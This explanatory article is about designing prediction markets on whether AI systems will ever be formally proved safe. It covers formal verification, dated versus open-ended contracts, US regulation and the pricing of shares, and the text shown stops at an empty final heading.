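# Prediction markets on whether an AI system will ever be proved safe

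## What it means for a question to be settled only by proof

A prediction market is a market in shares that pay a fixed sum if a stated claim comes true. People trade such shares on elections, interest rates and wars, and outsiders read the price as a rough probability. For most of these questions, the answer becomes public by a known date, when the votes are counted or the central bank announces its rate. Some questions about the safety of AI systems have no such date, such as whether anyone will ever prove mathematically that a certain deployed model cannot do a certain forbidden thing. The proof might appear next week, in forty years or never. Several rival designs exist for running a market on such a question, and all of them rest on a few ideas from finance and logic.

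### Shares, prices and resolution

According to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*, a "Yes" contract may pay $1 if the event occurs before the contract expires, and nothing otherwise. A "No" contract pays $1 if the event does not occur. Suppose a "Yes" contract costs $0.30. A trader who thinks the event has a 40% chance of occurring expects $0.40 back for each $0.30 spent, so she buys "Yes" and pushes its price up. A trader who thinks the chance is 20% does better buying "No" at $0.70, for an expected $0.80, which pushes the price of "Yes" down. The price stabilizes when the money on the two sides balances.

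On Polymarket, a large prediction market that runs on a blockchain, the dollar comes from the two buyers. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) describes how one digital dollar always exchanges for a pair of shares, one YES and one NO. When an order to buy YES at $0.30 meets an order to buy NO at $0.70, the software takes the combined dollar and creates a new pair. That dollar is the collateral, the money that guarantees the losing side can pay, and it stays locked up for as long as the pair exists. According to the paper, the price can be read as a probability only if traders are indifferent to risk and money later is worth as much as money now. The second condition nearly holds for a contract that ends next month, but it plainly fails for one that might run forty years.

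Prediction markets are no longer small. The US derivatives regulator, the CFTC, puts 2025 trading on the platforms registered with it at more than $25 billion in *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). On Polymarket alone, Fan and colleagues counted 1.24 billion trades in 2.37 million markets between November 2022 and September 2026.

Resolving a market means declaring its question settled and paying the contract holders. Each market has written resolution criteria that specify what evidence settles the question and who decides. On Polymarket, someone proposes an outcome, any participant can dispute it within a set window, and holders of a separate token vote on disputes. So even an ordinary market pays according to the declared outcome, which usually matches what happened but may not. A dated contract resolves NO if the event has not happened by a stated day. An open-ended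 contract stays open until a proof or a refutation appears.

### Formal verification

Formal verification means proving, in a form a computer can check, that a system meets a specification, which is an exact statement of what the system must or must not do. "The model is harmless" is too vague to be a specification, but "The model's output never contains this particular 20-character password, whatever the input" is one, because a program can check whether any given output contains the password.

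The word "proof" has an equally exact meaning here. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives a definition that goes back to the mathematician David Hilbert. A proof is a finite sequence of formal statements, each of which either is an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier statements of the forms "A" and "A implies B". Checking such a sequence takes no insight, but *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that people leave the job to software because there are so many steps.

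Software of this kind is called a proof assistant. Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as a programming language and proof assistant for writing precise definitions, statements and formal proofs. It comes with Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that others have already verified.

Checking a proof can be much easier than finding one. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with the permitted length, so the search can be hopeless, but a complete checker for one proof system, MetaMath, takes about 300 lines of Python. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that humanity should deploy powerful AI only with machine-checkable proofs of safety, and much of their optimism comes from this difference.

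The best-known example of verification on real software is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls what every other program on the machine may touch). Its developers wrote a specification of the kernel's behaviour and, in 2009, finished proving with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL that the code does exactly what the specification describes. By their account, more than fifteen years of testing and use since then have revealed no functional errors in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code, though defects did turn up in the unverified parts. A proof can establish that none of the bugs ruled out by the specification remain, whereas testing can only reveal individual bugs.

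The guarantee has limits. *What the Proofs Assume* lists what seL4's developers took on trust, including the hardware, about 340 lines of handwritten assembly on one type of processor, and about 1,200 lines of start-up code. The developers also still test verified code to check whether the specification describes what they wanted. People disagree about how much an AI safety proof may assume.

### True, provable, proved

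Three questions about a model and the password specification above are easy to confuse. The first is whether the model has the specified property, the second is whether a proof of this exists, and the third is whether anyone will find a proof that the people in charge of deciding accept. A market on "will this model be proved safe?" pays out based only on the third.

The Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the prime numbers, is a good example because all the dates are known. Bernhard Riemann formulated it in 1859. If it is true, it was already true then. It was also provable then in Nesterov's sense, which requires only that some valid sequence of steps ends in the statement, whether or not anybody has written those steps down. But nobody had proved it until November 20, 2026, when the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. *A Claimed Proof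 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) notes that there was no conventional paper, only a four-page note and source code for Lean.

On the day of release, Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) recorded that an independent checking program had accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified all 17 million lines in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the problem, still listed it as unsolved. According to a Chinese news report, 科学网's *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026), the prize rules require formal publication, at least two years of scrutiny and wide acceptance before the award process can begin.

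The same proof could lead two contracts on "the Riemann hypothesis will be proved by the end of 2026" to resolve differently. The contract would resolve YES if its criteria name a certificate from the Lean community, but NO if they name eligibility for the Clay prize.

A proof checked by a computer may also turn out not to be a proof of the claim in question. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, discusses the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45% of them with some Lean code. According to a passage that the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted from the post, the code for around 38 of 290 results does not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did. Lean guarantees the statement in the file, but somebody still has to compare that statement with the claim people care about. The Lean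 and Mathlib communities used two independent tools to make this comparison for the Riemann hypothesis.

An AI model is probably usually in the same situation as the Riemann hypothesis in 1900. The model may well have the property, and a proof may well exist, but nobody has one. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2024) remarks that real markets on questions without a fixed settlement date often amount to predicting whether a sentence will be proven, rather than whether it is true. A price of $0.05 on "someone will formally verify this model by 2035" is therefore no evidence that the model is dangerous. Traders could be nearly sure that it never prints the password and still pay only five cents, because they doubt that anyone will do the work of proving it.

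### Verifiable and falsifiable claims

Claims also differ in whether they can ever be shown true or shown false. A verifiable claim will be shown true at some finite time if it is true, but may never be shown false if it is false. A falsifiable claim will be shown false at some finite time if it is false, but may never be shown true if it is true. In an example from Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, "Bob will die" is verifiable and "Bob is immortal" is falsifiable, since Bob could reach any age and still die later. Similarly, "this program halts" is verifiable, because we can run the program and wait for it to stop, and "this program never halts" is falsifiable.

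"This system will be verified some day" is a verifiable claim, because YES wins once someone produces an accepted proof. Thirty years of failed attempts do not show that NO has won, since a proof could still arrive in year thirty-one.

The claim "No input ever makes this system do X" is falsifiable, because one counterexample, an input that makes the system do X, would disprove it. Observation alone can never establish that the claim is true, even after a million inputs that don't make the system do X. That requires a proof that covers every input.

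A counterexample to the claim that the system "never does X" also gives the NO side of the verification question an outright win, because nobody can soundly prove a false statement. But if the system has the property, no counterexample will ever appear, and NO holders in an open-ended contract may be right forever without being paid.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe a scheme in which payment follows the same asymmetry. A share in a verifiable claim pays $1 when the claim is shown true. A share in a falsifiable claim pays $1 immediately, and the holder must return the dollar if the claim is shown false. They also discuss statements that are neither verifiable nor falsifiable, which need a different scheme.

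### A model with 10^5000 inputs

For an ordinary language model, the claim "no input ever makes this system do X" can in principle be settled, because the number of possible inputs is finite.

Fix the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Fix the arithmetic too, so that the computer rounds in the same way and in the same order every time. Let the model always choose its most probable next token (a token is a word or fragment of a word), and cap the length of its answer. Now the same input always gives the same output, and every run ends. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and every input is exactly 1,000 tokens long, there are 100,000 choices for each of 1,000 positions:

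(10^5)^1000 = 10^5000 inputs.

(Allowing shorter inputs as well adds only about 0.001% to the total.)

Because the number of possible inputs is finite, a program can run the model on every one and look for the password in each output. This procedure always ends with the right answer, so the property is decidable. The same is true of any specification that a program can check on a single input and output. If such a property holds across a finite set of inputs, the complete record of the runs counts as a proof.

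The obstacle to checking every input is the amount of computation it would take. If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe were a computer that had tested 10^18 inputs a second since the Big Bang, together they would have covered less than one part in 10^4884 of the list.

A useful proof has to reason about all the inputs together instead of listing them, and whether a short proof exists depends on how the system is built. If a simple filter deletes the password from every output before anyone sees it, the proof concerns only the filter, and a student could write it. If there is no such filter and the guarantee has to come from billions of weights, there may be no proof much shorter than checking every input, or there may be one that nobody has thought of.

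Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every structure satisfying a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms, and on the fact that even the largest computers have only finitely many states. The conclusion is right for a precisely stated property of the computer itself, though exhaustive checking already establishes it without the theorem. But the argument shows only that a proof exists. It doesn't help somebody pricing a contract judge whether anyone will find one.

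An agent that runs for ever on one machine with fixed memory still has finitely many states. A terabyte of memory has about 10^(2.4 trillion) possible states, far more than 10^5000, but in principle one could work out which of them the agent can ever reach. This argument fails if the agent can keep adding memory, because the number of possible states is then unlimited. In that case, "it never does X" has the same form as "this program never halts". Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can decide questions of that form correctly for every program.

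A claim about an unlimited agent can also be true but unprovable from a given set of axioms. For example, an agent might work through all possible proofs from the standard axioms of set theory, one after another, and do X only if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, the agent never does X. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that these axioms, if consistent, cannot prove that the agent never does X. A stronger set of axioms can, so for unlimited agents, "a proof exists" is incomplete unless it specifies the axioms.

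It may still be possible to prove some unlimited agents safe. The standard technique is to find an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that each step preserves, so that it holds however long the system runs. Proofs about seL4 rely on invariants. The agent in the last paragraph is contrived, and a designer who wants a provable system can avoid building anything like it.

### Four fates

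A question of the form "will anyone verify that this system never does X?" can end up in one of four places.

A market can pay out on either a proof or a refutation of the property, provided its criteria describe both. If someone proves the property, the YES side collects once the body named in the criteria accepts the proof. Someone may instead refute it with a counterexample, which can happen at any time and requires no mathematics, only running the system and looking at the result.

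The question may also stay open, with no proof or counterexample found even though people with a reason to look are still looking. The Riemann hypothesis has been open for 167 years. If the question is still open at the deadline, a dated contract resolves NO, while an open-ended contract keeps traders' collateral locked up.

The last possibility is that the developer withdraws the model before anyone settles the question. Mathematicians rarely face this problem, because a conjecture about prime numbers does not go out of service. The developer may also replace the model and perhaps delete its weights, which removes the reason to verify it and possibly the means. A proof about the old weights may not apply to the new ones. The developers of seL4, for example, publish a list of the configurations their proofs cover, and they have found defects in configurations outside it. The question about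 the withdrawn model still has a true answer, but once the weights are gone, nobody can test the model to show that a safety claim is false. If the weights are public, an outsider might keep testing for years, so whether the question is open or abandoned depends partly on who still has a copy. The resolution criteria have to specify in advance whether withdrawal means NO, a refund or an indefinite wait, and traders will price the contract differently under each.

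## The case for giving the question a deadline

A closing date removes the difficulty about withdrawn models. A contract that reads "someone will formally verify this model by December 31, 2035" needs no clause about the developer retiring the model. If the developer retires it in 2029, traders will see that a proof has become unlikely, the price of YES will fall towards zero, and the NO holders will collect in January 2036.

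The deadline also makes the claim falsifiable. An accepted proof would confirm "This system will be verified some day", but the absence of one could never refute it, because a proof might still come later. If the claim is "This system will be verified by the end of 2035", everyone can see once 2036 begins whether an accepted proof has appeared.

Most of the case for dated contracts is that every pair of shares pays someone by a date both sides know when they trade. A trader can work out the yearly return on a position, compare it with what the same money would earn elsewhere, and put the money into another question when the contract ends.

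A deadline also lets forecasters measure their accuracy. A common measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where YES counts as 1 and NO as 0. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a 25% chance to a proof by 2030 scores 0.0625 if none arrives and 0.5625 if one does. One score means little, but after a hundred such questions she can check whether the events she put at 25% happened about a quarter of the time. Open-ended questions do not allow this check because they settle only when someone finds a proof or a counterexample. A forecaster who predicted a proof every time would rarely be scored as wrong.

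Deadlines also make forecasts more useful to the people who rely on them. A government deciding whether to require verified models from 2030 needs to know whether anyone can supply them by then, and a proof in 2090 would come too late to affect that decision.

### A single deadline

The simplest form of the question has one date. *Prediction*, by the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025), argued that AI is about to make formal verification vastly cheaper, and that AI-written code needs it because a proof would let people skip reviewing the code. He concluded that verification is likely to go mainstream "in the foreseeable future". He gave no date, so the prediction could never be shown wrong, however many years passed. People could also argue indefinitely about what "mainstream" means.

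A user of Manifold, a site where people trade with play money, turned the prediction into a question with a deadline. *Will formal verification become "mainstream" before 2031?* resolves YES if a language made mainly for verification or proof, such as Lean, Isabelle or Dafny, enters the top ten of the TIOBE index, a monthly popularity ranking of programming languages, before January 1, 2031. According to the market's description, verification has stayed rare because it takes so much work. The seL4 team needed 20 person-years and about 200,000 lines of proof to verify a kernel of 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 lines of proof for each line of code. The few people who traded on the question put the chance at 17%.

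The 17% applies to the TIOBE ranking, though, and only indirectly to Kleppmann's thesis. He imagines programmers stating the properties they want and leaving both the code and the proof to an AI. Verification could then be everywhere even if few people learn Lean. The criteria also exclude a mainstream language that adds verification as a feature, unless using it becomes standard practice for that language. So the market could resolve NO in 2031 even if Kleppmann is largely right. This is a drawback of using a criterion that nobody can dispute, and an open-ended contract would have it too.

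### A ladder of deadlines

A contract with one deadline gives only one estimate of the probability that the event will happen by that date. To learn more, a platform can list a ladder of contracts on the same event with successive deadlines.

Suppose the prices for "a proof by this year" are 10% for 2028, 25% for 2030 and 45% for 2035. Subtracting neighbouring prices gives the chance that the proof arrives in each interval: 15% between 2028 and 2030, and 20% between 2030 and 2035. These figures are chances as seen from today. Somebody who wants to know how likely a proof will be once 2028 has passed without one has to divide by the chance of getting that far:

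chance of a proof between 2028 and 2030, given none before = 0.15 / 0.90 ≈ 17%

chance of a proof between 2030 and 2035, given none before = 0.20 / 0.75 ≈ 27%

If F(t) is the price of a contract on a proof by deadline t, the implied chance of a proof between s and t, given none by s, is (F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s)).

These traders expect progress to slow slightly. They put 17% on the earlier interval and 27% on the later one, but the earlier interval is two years long and the later one is five. Spread evenly, that is about 8.7% a year before 2030 and 6.0% a year after it.

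Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* is a real ladder of contracts, with yearly deadlines up to 2040. The conjectures come from a Wikipedia list as of August 1, 2025. When an AI posts a valid proof of one of them, every later deadline resolves YES. If a year ends with no claimed proof, the contract for that deadline resolves NO a few weeks later. A joint effort by humans and AI counts only if the AI did more than 90% of the work. The table shows some of the market's prices at two times, with conditional probabilities calculated from the later prices.

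| Deadline | Price in late 2025 | Price in spring 2026 | Chance in the year just before the deadline, given no earlier proof (spring 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| before 2027 | 13% | 29% | – |
| before 2028 | 23% | 42% | 18% |
| before 2029 | 39% | 50% | 14% |
| before 2030 | 43% | 53% | 6% |
| before 2031 | 56% | 60% | 15% |
| before 2032 | 65% | 68% | 20% |
| before 2033 | 63% | 66% | below zero |

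Between the two dates, the price for a proof before 2027 more than doubled, while the price for 2033 rose by three points. Traders had evidently changed their minds about how soon AI would solve one of these problems, and hardly at all about whether it would do so within seven years. A market with the single deadline of 2033 would have shown almost nothing happening. (AI settled the Jacobian conjecture, which is on the list, that July, as Fortune (2026) reported.)

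Two prices on the ladder are also inconsistent. A proof that arrives before 2032 also arrives before 2033, so the 2033 contract can never be worth less, yet it was two points cheaper on both occasions. In spring 2026, a trader could in principle have bought YES for 2033 at 66 cents and NO for 2032 at 32 cents, paying 98 cents for a pair that returns at least a dollar whatever happens. But the dollar might not come until early 2032, and two cents of play money is a small reward for waiting that long.

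Prices for the most distant deadlines can be even stranger. In late 2025, Manifold's prices put the chance of a proof before 2039 at 75% and before 2040 at 91%. Taken literally, these prices imply a 64% chance of a proof in 2039 if there has been none before then. Traders probably had no reason to single out that year, and a few careless trades in a nearly empty market would better explain the figure. Anyone calculating conditional chances from a series of deadlines should first check that enough people are trading each contract.

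### Forecasting the date itself

Metaculus, a forecasting site where people submit probabilities instead of buying shares, also takes forecasts of dates. Each forecaster spreads her probability over a range of years, and the site combines the answers. The range for its question *When will the abc conjecture be settled?* ends in 2100. (The abc conjecture concerns the prime factors of whole numbers a, b and c with a + b = c.) When eight people had answered, their combined median was February 2036. A quarter of the probability fell before September 2029 and another quarter after November 2061, including 8.8% beyond 2100.

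This is a ladder in another form: 25% by 2029, 50% by 2036, 75% by 2061 and about 91% by 2100. If the conjecture is still open in 2036, these forecasters give it an even chance of being resolved by late 2061. Nobody has to choose the deadlines beforehand, because one forecast implies a probability for every date in the range. But the whole forecast can't be scored until the event happens or the range ends, whereas a ladder with yearly deadlines produces a result each January.

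The word "settled" matters too, because a disproof would also settle the conjecture. One bad output is enough to disprove that an AI model has a safety property, so "when will someone settle this?" could have a very different answer from "when will someone prove it?"

Another variant excludes "never" as an outcome. Manifold's *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* sells shares in brackets of years. (The Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes for solving these problems.) If AI has solved none by January 1, 2051, the market resolves "Not Applicable" and Manifold returns traders' stakes, so someone convinced that AI will never solve one cannot profit from being right. The prices reflect only when AI would solve one, assuming it does so by that date.

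### What a deadline loses

A question with a deadline resolves NO even if the proof arrives one day late. In clearthis and Caracoa's *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, a Metaculus question with a deadline of July 2025, 73 forecasters put the chance at 1%. The deadline passed without a solution, so 1% was a good forecast. Less than seventeen months later, Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems. The forecasters had estimated only the chance of a solution by the deadline, so a reader who took the 1% as their view on whether AI could ever solve such a problem would have been badly misled. A commenter on a similar Manifold market, *Will an AI System Solve One of the Remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, made this distinction two years ahead, putting the chance by June 2025 at perhaps 5% and adding that a deadline of 2030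 or later would deserve a higher figure.

The effect of a deadline depends on which event has to happen before it. The ladder on 129 conjectures uses the day someone posts the proof and stays open while mathematicians debate it, so a slow review does not turn a YES into a NO. Manifold's *Will an AI solve any important mathematical conjecture before January 1st, 2030?* also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Read strictly, this means a correct proof released in 2028 would not count if the referees took until February 2030. Safety proofs for large systems may well take long to review, which is a reason to date the contract by the proof's release and allow extra time for judging it.

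A sharp cut-off can also tempt people working on a proof to delay announcing it. If the deadline is the end of December, a developer who finishes a proof that month could buy NO cheaply, announce the proof in January and collect.

The larger loss is that the prices don't measure the chance that a proof will ever be found. In the example with prices of 10%, 25% and 45%, the remaining 55% covers a proof in 2036, a proof in 2090, a counterexample, a model withdrawn by its developer and a problem that stays open forever. Someone who buys NO at 55 cents may expect any of these, so two traders can agree on every price in the ladder while disagreeing completely about whether a proof will ever come.

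Defenders of deadlines reply that the platform can keep adding contracts with later deadlines. When the 2028 contract expires, it lists one for 2040, and later one for 2050. This does help, because a proof by 2035 is also an eventual proof. A price of 45% for 2035 therefore implies at least a 45% chance of an eventual proof, and later deadlines can only raise that lower bound. A second series of contracts, on refutation, gives an upper bound. If traders give a 15% chance to a counterexample by 2035, and if the judges accept only sound proofs, the chance of an eventual proof is at most 85%. Adding later deadlines to both series brings the two bounds closer together.

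The gap need not close, however, because part of it may reflect the chance that neither a proof nor a counterexample ever appears. Extending the ladder one deadline at a time does not give traders a bet on eventual proof either. Suppose a trader is sure that a proof will come but has no idea when, and each year she buys one share of "a proof this year" for five cents. If the proof arrives in year twenty-one, she has paid $1.05 in total for a $1 payout, so she has lost money although she was right. She could instead buy a single contract with a deadline of 2100, but her money may then be locked up for most of a century, which the deadline was supposed to prevent.

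### Whether US rules require an expiry date

Another reason for operators to prefer deadlines might be that the law requires them. Manifold's play-money questions do not raise this issue, but an exchange that takes real money from the American public must register with the CFTC and follow its rules.

None of the main provisions sets a maximum length for a contract or requires an end date. The CFTC's June 2026 proposal on prediction markets quotes the statute's definition of a swap, the class of derivative in which the agency places many event contracts. The definition covers contracts whose payments depend on whether an event occurs, provided the event could have financial, economic or commercial consequences, but it does not mention a date by which the event must occur. Prediction markets and state gaming authorities are fighting in court over whether event contracts are swaps, according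 to the Congressional Research Service. In October 2026 the CFTC proposed to write event contracts into the definition, as Tupikova (2026) reported in *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition*.

The CFTC's listing rules, in the eCFR's *Provisions Common to Registered Entities*, include "termination or maturity dates" among the terms of a swap, but only "as applicable". An exchange can list a new contract by certifying that it complies with the law, as long as the CFTC receives the filing by the opening of the business day before the listing. It can also ask for approval, which takes 45 days, or 90 if the product is novel or complex. The special restrictions on event contracts apply to those about terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful activity.

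The final rule of December 4, 2026 revises those restrictions. Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*, explains that a contract now "involves" a listed activity only if an event in that activity determines how the contract settles. The CFTC must still consider whether such a contract is against the public interest before banning it. A contract that pays on the publication of a proof seems to avoid the restrictions under this test, but one that pays NO when somebody uses the model to commit a crime might not. A CFTC proposal from the day before covers advertising, bonuses, the display of odds and credit-card funding, and a November rule covers data reporting. Gayed's account of the three documents mentions no limit on how long a contract may run.

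The CFTC has addressed missing expiry dates in another market. Its policy statement on perpetual contracts, in the Federal Register (2026), accompanied an order allowing an exchange to list a bitcoin contract that never expires. An ordinary futures price converges with the price of the underlying asset on the expiry date. A perpetual contract has no such date, so regular payments between its two sides push its price back towards the asset's current price. The CFTC wants exchanges to seek approval for perpetuals on other kinds of assets instead of certifying them, partly because the reference price has to be reliable at every payment for as long as the contract exists. The statement is not binding, and the exchange operator CME is challenging the bitcoin approval in court, according to McDermott's *CFTC signals regulation shift as CME challenges perpetuals classification*.

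An open-ended contract on a proof does not fit this description well. An undiscovered proof has no current price to which regular payments could tie the contract, and the contract needs reliable evidence only once, when somebody claims to have settled the question. But it would also have no expiry date, and the CFTC could easily treat it as novel. An exchange could reasonably argue that the rules permit such a contract, though it should expect questions before trading begins. A contract with a distant deadline would be less novel. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Market That Never Sleeps* records that US exchanges had listed cryptocurrency futures with expiry dates up to 25 years away before the CFTC allowed true perpetuals.

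## The case for leaving the contract open until a proof appears

Someone who is sure that a proof will come, but doesn't know when, can lose money on a series of one-year contracts even if she is right. With an open-ended contract, she can buy one YES share that pays $1 when someone proves the claim, whether that takes two years or sixty.

Some decisions depend on whether a proof will ever come. A funder deciding whether to support verification research for decades wants to know if the work can succeed at all, and has no special interest in whether it succeeds by 2035. Every contract on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with a deadline before November 20, 2026 would have resolved NO. Those resolutions would have been correct, but anyone who took them as evidence against an eventual proof would have been misled throughout the 167 years since the hypothesis was posed.

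In *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990), the economist Robin Hanson proposed that scientists bet on disputed claims, and continental drift was one of his examples. Alfred Wegener published the theory in 1915 and died in 1930. His contemporaries thought it impossible, and geologists did not begin to take it seriously until the 1960s, so a contract with a deadline of 1945 would have paid his opponents. Hanson imagined Wegener offering a small bet at odds that implied at least a 20% chance of vindication. He suggested that a body of geologists might judge the bet after a century, but he also wanted judges to be able to postpone a verdict.

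Existing markets offer little precedent for an open-ended contract. *SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain prediction markets, defines every event contract as having a resolution time, with no outcome before it and one fixed outcome from then on. An open-ended contract has to allow for the possibility that this time never arrives. Polymarket sells contracts that never expire, but *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) explains that these track outside prices, such as those of commodities and cryptocurrencies, and have no event to resolve.

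### Paid on proof, or paid first

The two assets that Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe, one for verifiable claims and one for falsifiable claims, both work without a deadline.

"Someone will verify this system" is a verifiable claim. A buyer of a share in it pays the price on the first day and can never owe more.

A share in the falsifiable claim "no input ever makes this system do X" pays a dollar immediately, and the holder owes it back if a counterexample is found. If the share costs 76 cents, the buyer is 24 cents better off for as long as the claim survives. If money later were worth as much as money now, 76 cents would be a fair price for someone who sees a 24% chance of a counterexample.

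This arrangement needs collateral, because otherwise anyone could buy a million shares, collect $240,000 and disappear before a counterexample appears. Even an honest buyer might be bankrupt or dead by then. The platform therefore has to keep the dollar, of which the buyer has contributed 76 cents and the trader on the other side 24 cents. That trader collects the dollar if a counterexample appears. These are the usual YES and NO shares on whether anyone will refute the claim.

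The buyer is "paid immediately", but the dollar is locked up and she cannot spend it. Until it is released, she can earn only interest, and only if the platform passes it on. A sound proof that the system never does X would free her dollar, since no counterexample could then appear. Without a proof, the dollar may stay locked up even after the developer has deleted the model.

The NO side of "someone will verify this system" is in the same position.

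### What a YES share is worth

Even a near-certain dollar costs less than a dollar if the buyer has to wait for it. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, give the example of a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. NO traded at around 96 cents for months, though hardly anyone can have thought YES had a 4% chance. A buyer at that price earned about 4.2% for locking up her money for most of the year. Gebele and Matthes model a price as the probability of winning multiplied by a discount factor, e^(−rτ) for a wait of τ years, where r is the yearly return traders demand to cover what the money could earn elsewhere, the inconvenience of not having it, and the risk that the platform fails.

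In an open-ended contract nobody knows τ, so the discount has to be averaged over all the possible waits. The simplest assumption is that if a proof is ever going to come, it is equally likely to come in any given month, however long people have already waited. The wait then has an exponential distribution with some rate a per year, and its average length is 1/a years. The average discount is

∫₀^∞ a·e^(−at) · e^(−rt) dt = a/(a + r).

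If q is the probability that a proof ever comes, then

value of a YES share = q · a/(a + r).

If traders see an 80% chance of an eventual proof, with an average wait of 20 years (so a = 0.05) and a return of 5% a year, the discount factor is 0.05/0.10, or one half. They will therefore pay 40 cents for a share instead of 80.

If the proof were certain to come either in exactly 20 years or never, the share would be worth only 29 cents. Uncertainty about the date makes the share worth more, because a proof that comes ten years early adds more value than one that comes ten years late takes away.

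Early proofs account for most of the 40 cents. Of the proofs that eventually arrive, 39% arrive within ten years, and they supply 63% of the share's value. The traders in this example see an 11% chance that the proof will take more than forty years, which adds only 0.7 cents to the price. An otherwise identical contract with a forty-year deadline would cost just over 39 cents. This weakens the argument that traders can bet on the right question only if the contract is open-ended, since they would pay almost nothing extra to remove the deadline. Removing it would still matter a good deal to someone holding a share in year forty-one, when the forty-year contract would have expired.

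The price does not reveal the chance of eventual proof either. Many combinations of q and a produce the same 40 cents:

| Average wait, if a proof comes | Chance that a proof ever comes | Chance of a proof within ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | 44% | 44% |
| 5 years | 50% | 43% |
| 10 years | 60% | 38% |
| 20 years | 80% | 31% |
| 30 years | 100% | 28% |

A price of 40 cents is therefore compatible both with certainty that a proof will come and with a belief that it probably won't. It establishes only that the chance is at least 40%, a lower bound like the one a ladder of deadlines gives. The last column suggests that running a ten-year contract alongside the open-ended one could narrow the range. But the inference depends on the exponential assumption, and traders might instead expect thirty quiet years followed by a burst of results. It also depends on r. If traders demand 10%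 a year instead of 5%, an 80% chance with an average wait of 20 years is worth 27 cents.

Gebele and Matthes point out that the price of an ordinary contract drifts upwards as settlement approaches, if nobody changes their mind about the outcome. An open-ended contract has no settlement date, and under the exponential assumption the expected remaining wait stays at 20 years however many have passed. Each year without a proof is also some evidence that none is coming. After 20 years, the 80% probability of a proof should have fallen to 60% and the share price to 30 cents. After 40 years, the figures are 35% and 18 cents.

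But a buyer can sell her share before the contract settles. Hanson observes that fifty-year-olds buy bonds that mature in forty years, without counting on living to ninety, because they can sell them at any time. Suppose a team verifies the property for a smaller model, and traders now see a 90% chance of a proof for the full one, with an average wait of five years. The share rises from 40 cents to 72, and someone who expected the breakthrough can sell at a profit before there is a proof for the full model. Wegener, or his children, could also have sold once the evidence began to favour his theory.

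### What the NO side earns

If the system has the property, no counterexample will ever appear, so the locked dollar can never go to NO holders. YES holders collect it if a proof appears, and otherwise it stays locked. A NO share can therefore be worth something only because of the interest.

If the platform pays that interest to the NO holder, she receives about five cents a year until somebody proves the claim. At a 5% return, five cents a year for ever is worth a dollar today. If the payments stop after T years, they are worth 1 − e^(−rT). Averaging over all the possibilities gives

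value of a NO share = (1 − q) + q · (1 − a/(a + r)) = 1 − q · a/(a + r).

With the same numbers as before, the NO share is worth 20 cents + 40 cents = 60 cents. The YES and NO shares must add up to a dollar because their two holders together own the dollar and everything it earns. Someone who locks up a dollar, sells the YES share for 40 cents and keeps the NO share has therefore made a fair trade.

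These traders pay 60 cents for a NO share even though they put the chance that no proof ever comes at only 20%. That chance accounts for 20 cents of the price, and the other 40 are the interest they expect to collect before a proof if one does come. The NO share resembles a bond with no maturity date that pays over 8% a year on its price and becomes worthless if a proof appears.

Traders can use the same formula to value a share in "no input ever makes this system do X", with a counterexample in place of the proof. If they think a counterexample has a 30% chance of appearing, after an average wait of five years, the share is worth 76 cents.

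If the platform keeps the interest, a NO share held to the end is worth nothing. Anyone who sells YES has to lock up a dollar to create a pair of shares and is left with the NO share, so she needs a full dollar for the YES share to break even. Buyers will pay only 40 cents, so no one will sell YES and there is no market. A small chance of refutation hardly helps. If traders see a 10% chance of a counterexample, with the same average wait of 20 years, NO is worth five cents, and the pair that costs a dollar to create is worth 45 cents.

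On platforms that exchange a complete pair of shares for the locked dollar, the seller can get out early by buying back a YES share and handing in both. But suppose she put in 60 cents of her own and waited 20 years without a proof, until YES had fallen to 30 cents. She would get 70 cents back, a return of less than 1% a year, and would have lost her 60 cents if a proof had come. Only someone who expected other traders to give up on a proof quickly would sell YES.

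A platform could also save the interest for whoever wins. In Hanson's design, the locked asset could be, instead of cash, a share in an investment fund that grows while traders wait. The YES side then loses nothing by waiting, and the price equals the chance of eventual proof. If that chance is 80%, a YES share is worth 80% of a fund share. But the NO side again has nothing to collect, so a YES and NO pair that costs a full fund share is worth only 80% of one, and a sponsor who wanted the forecast would have to make up the difference. Paying the interest to NO holders keeps the market going but makes the price hard to interpret. Hanson also mentions using the interest a bank earns on stakes to pay an impartial judge, but that would leave less for the NO side.

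### The nearest working examples

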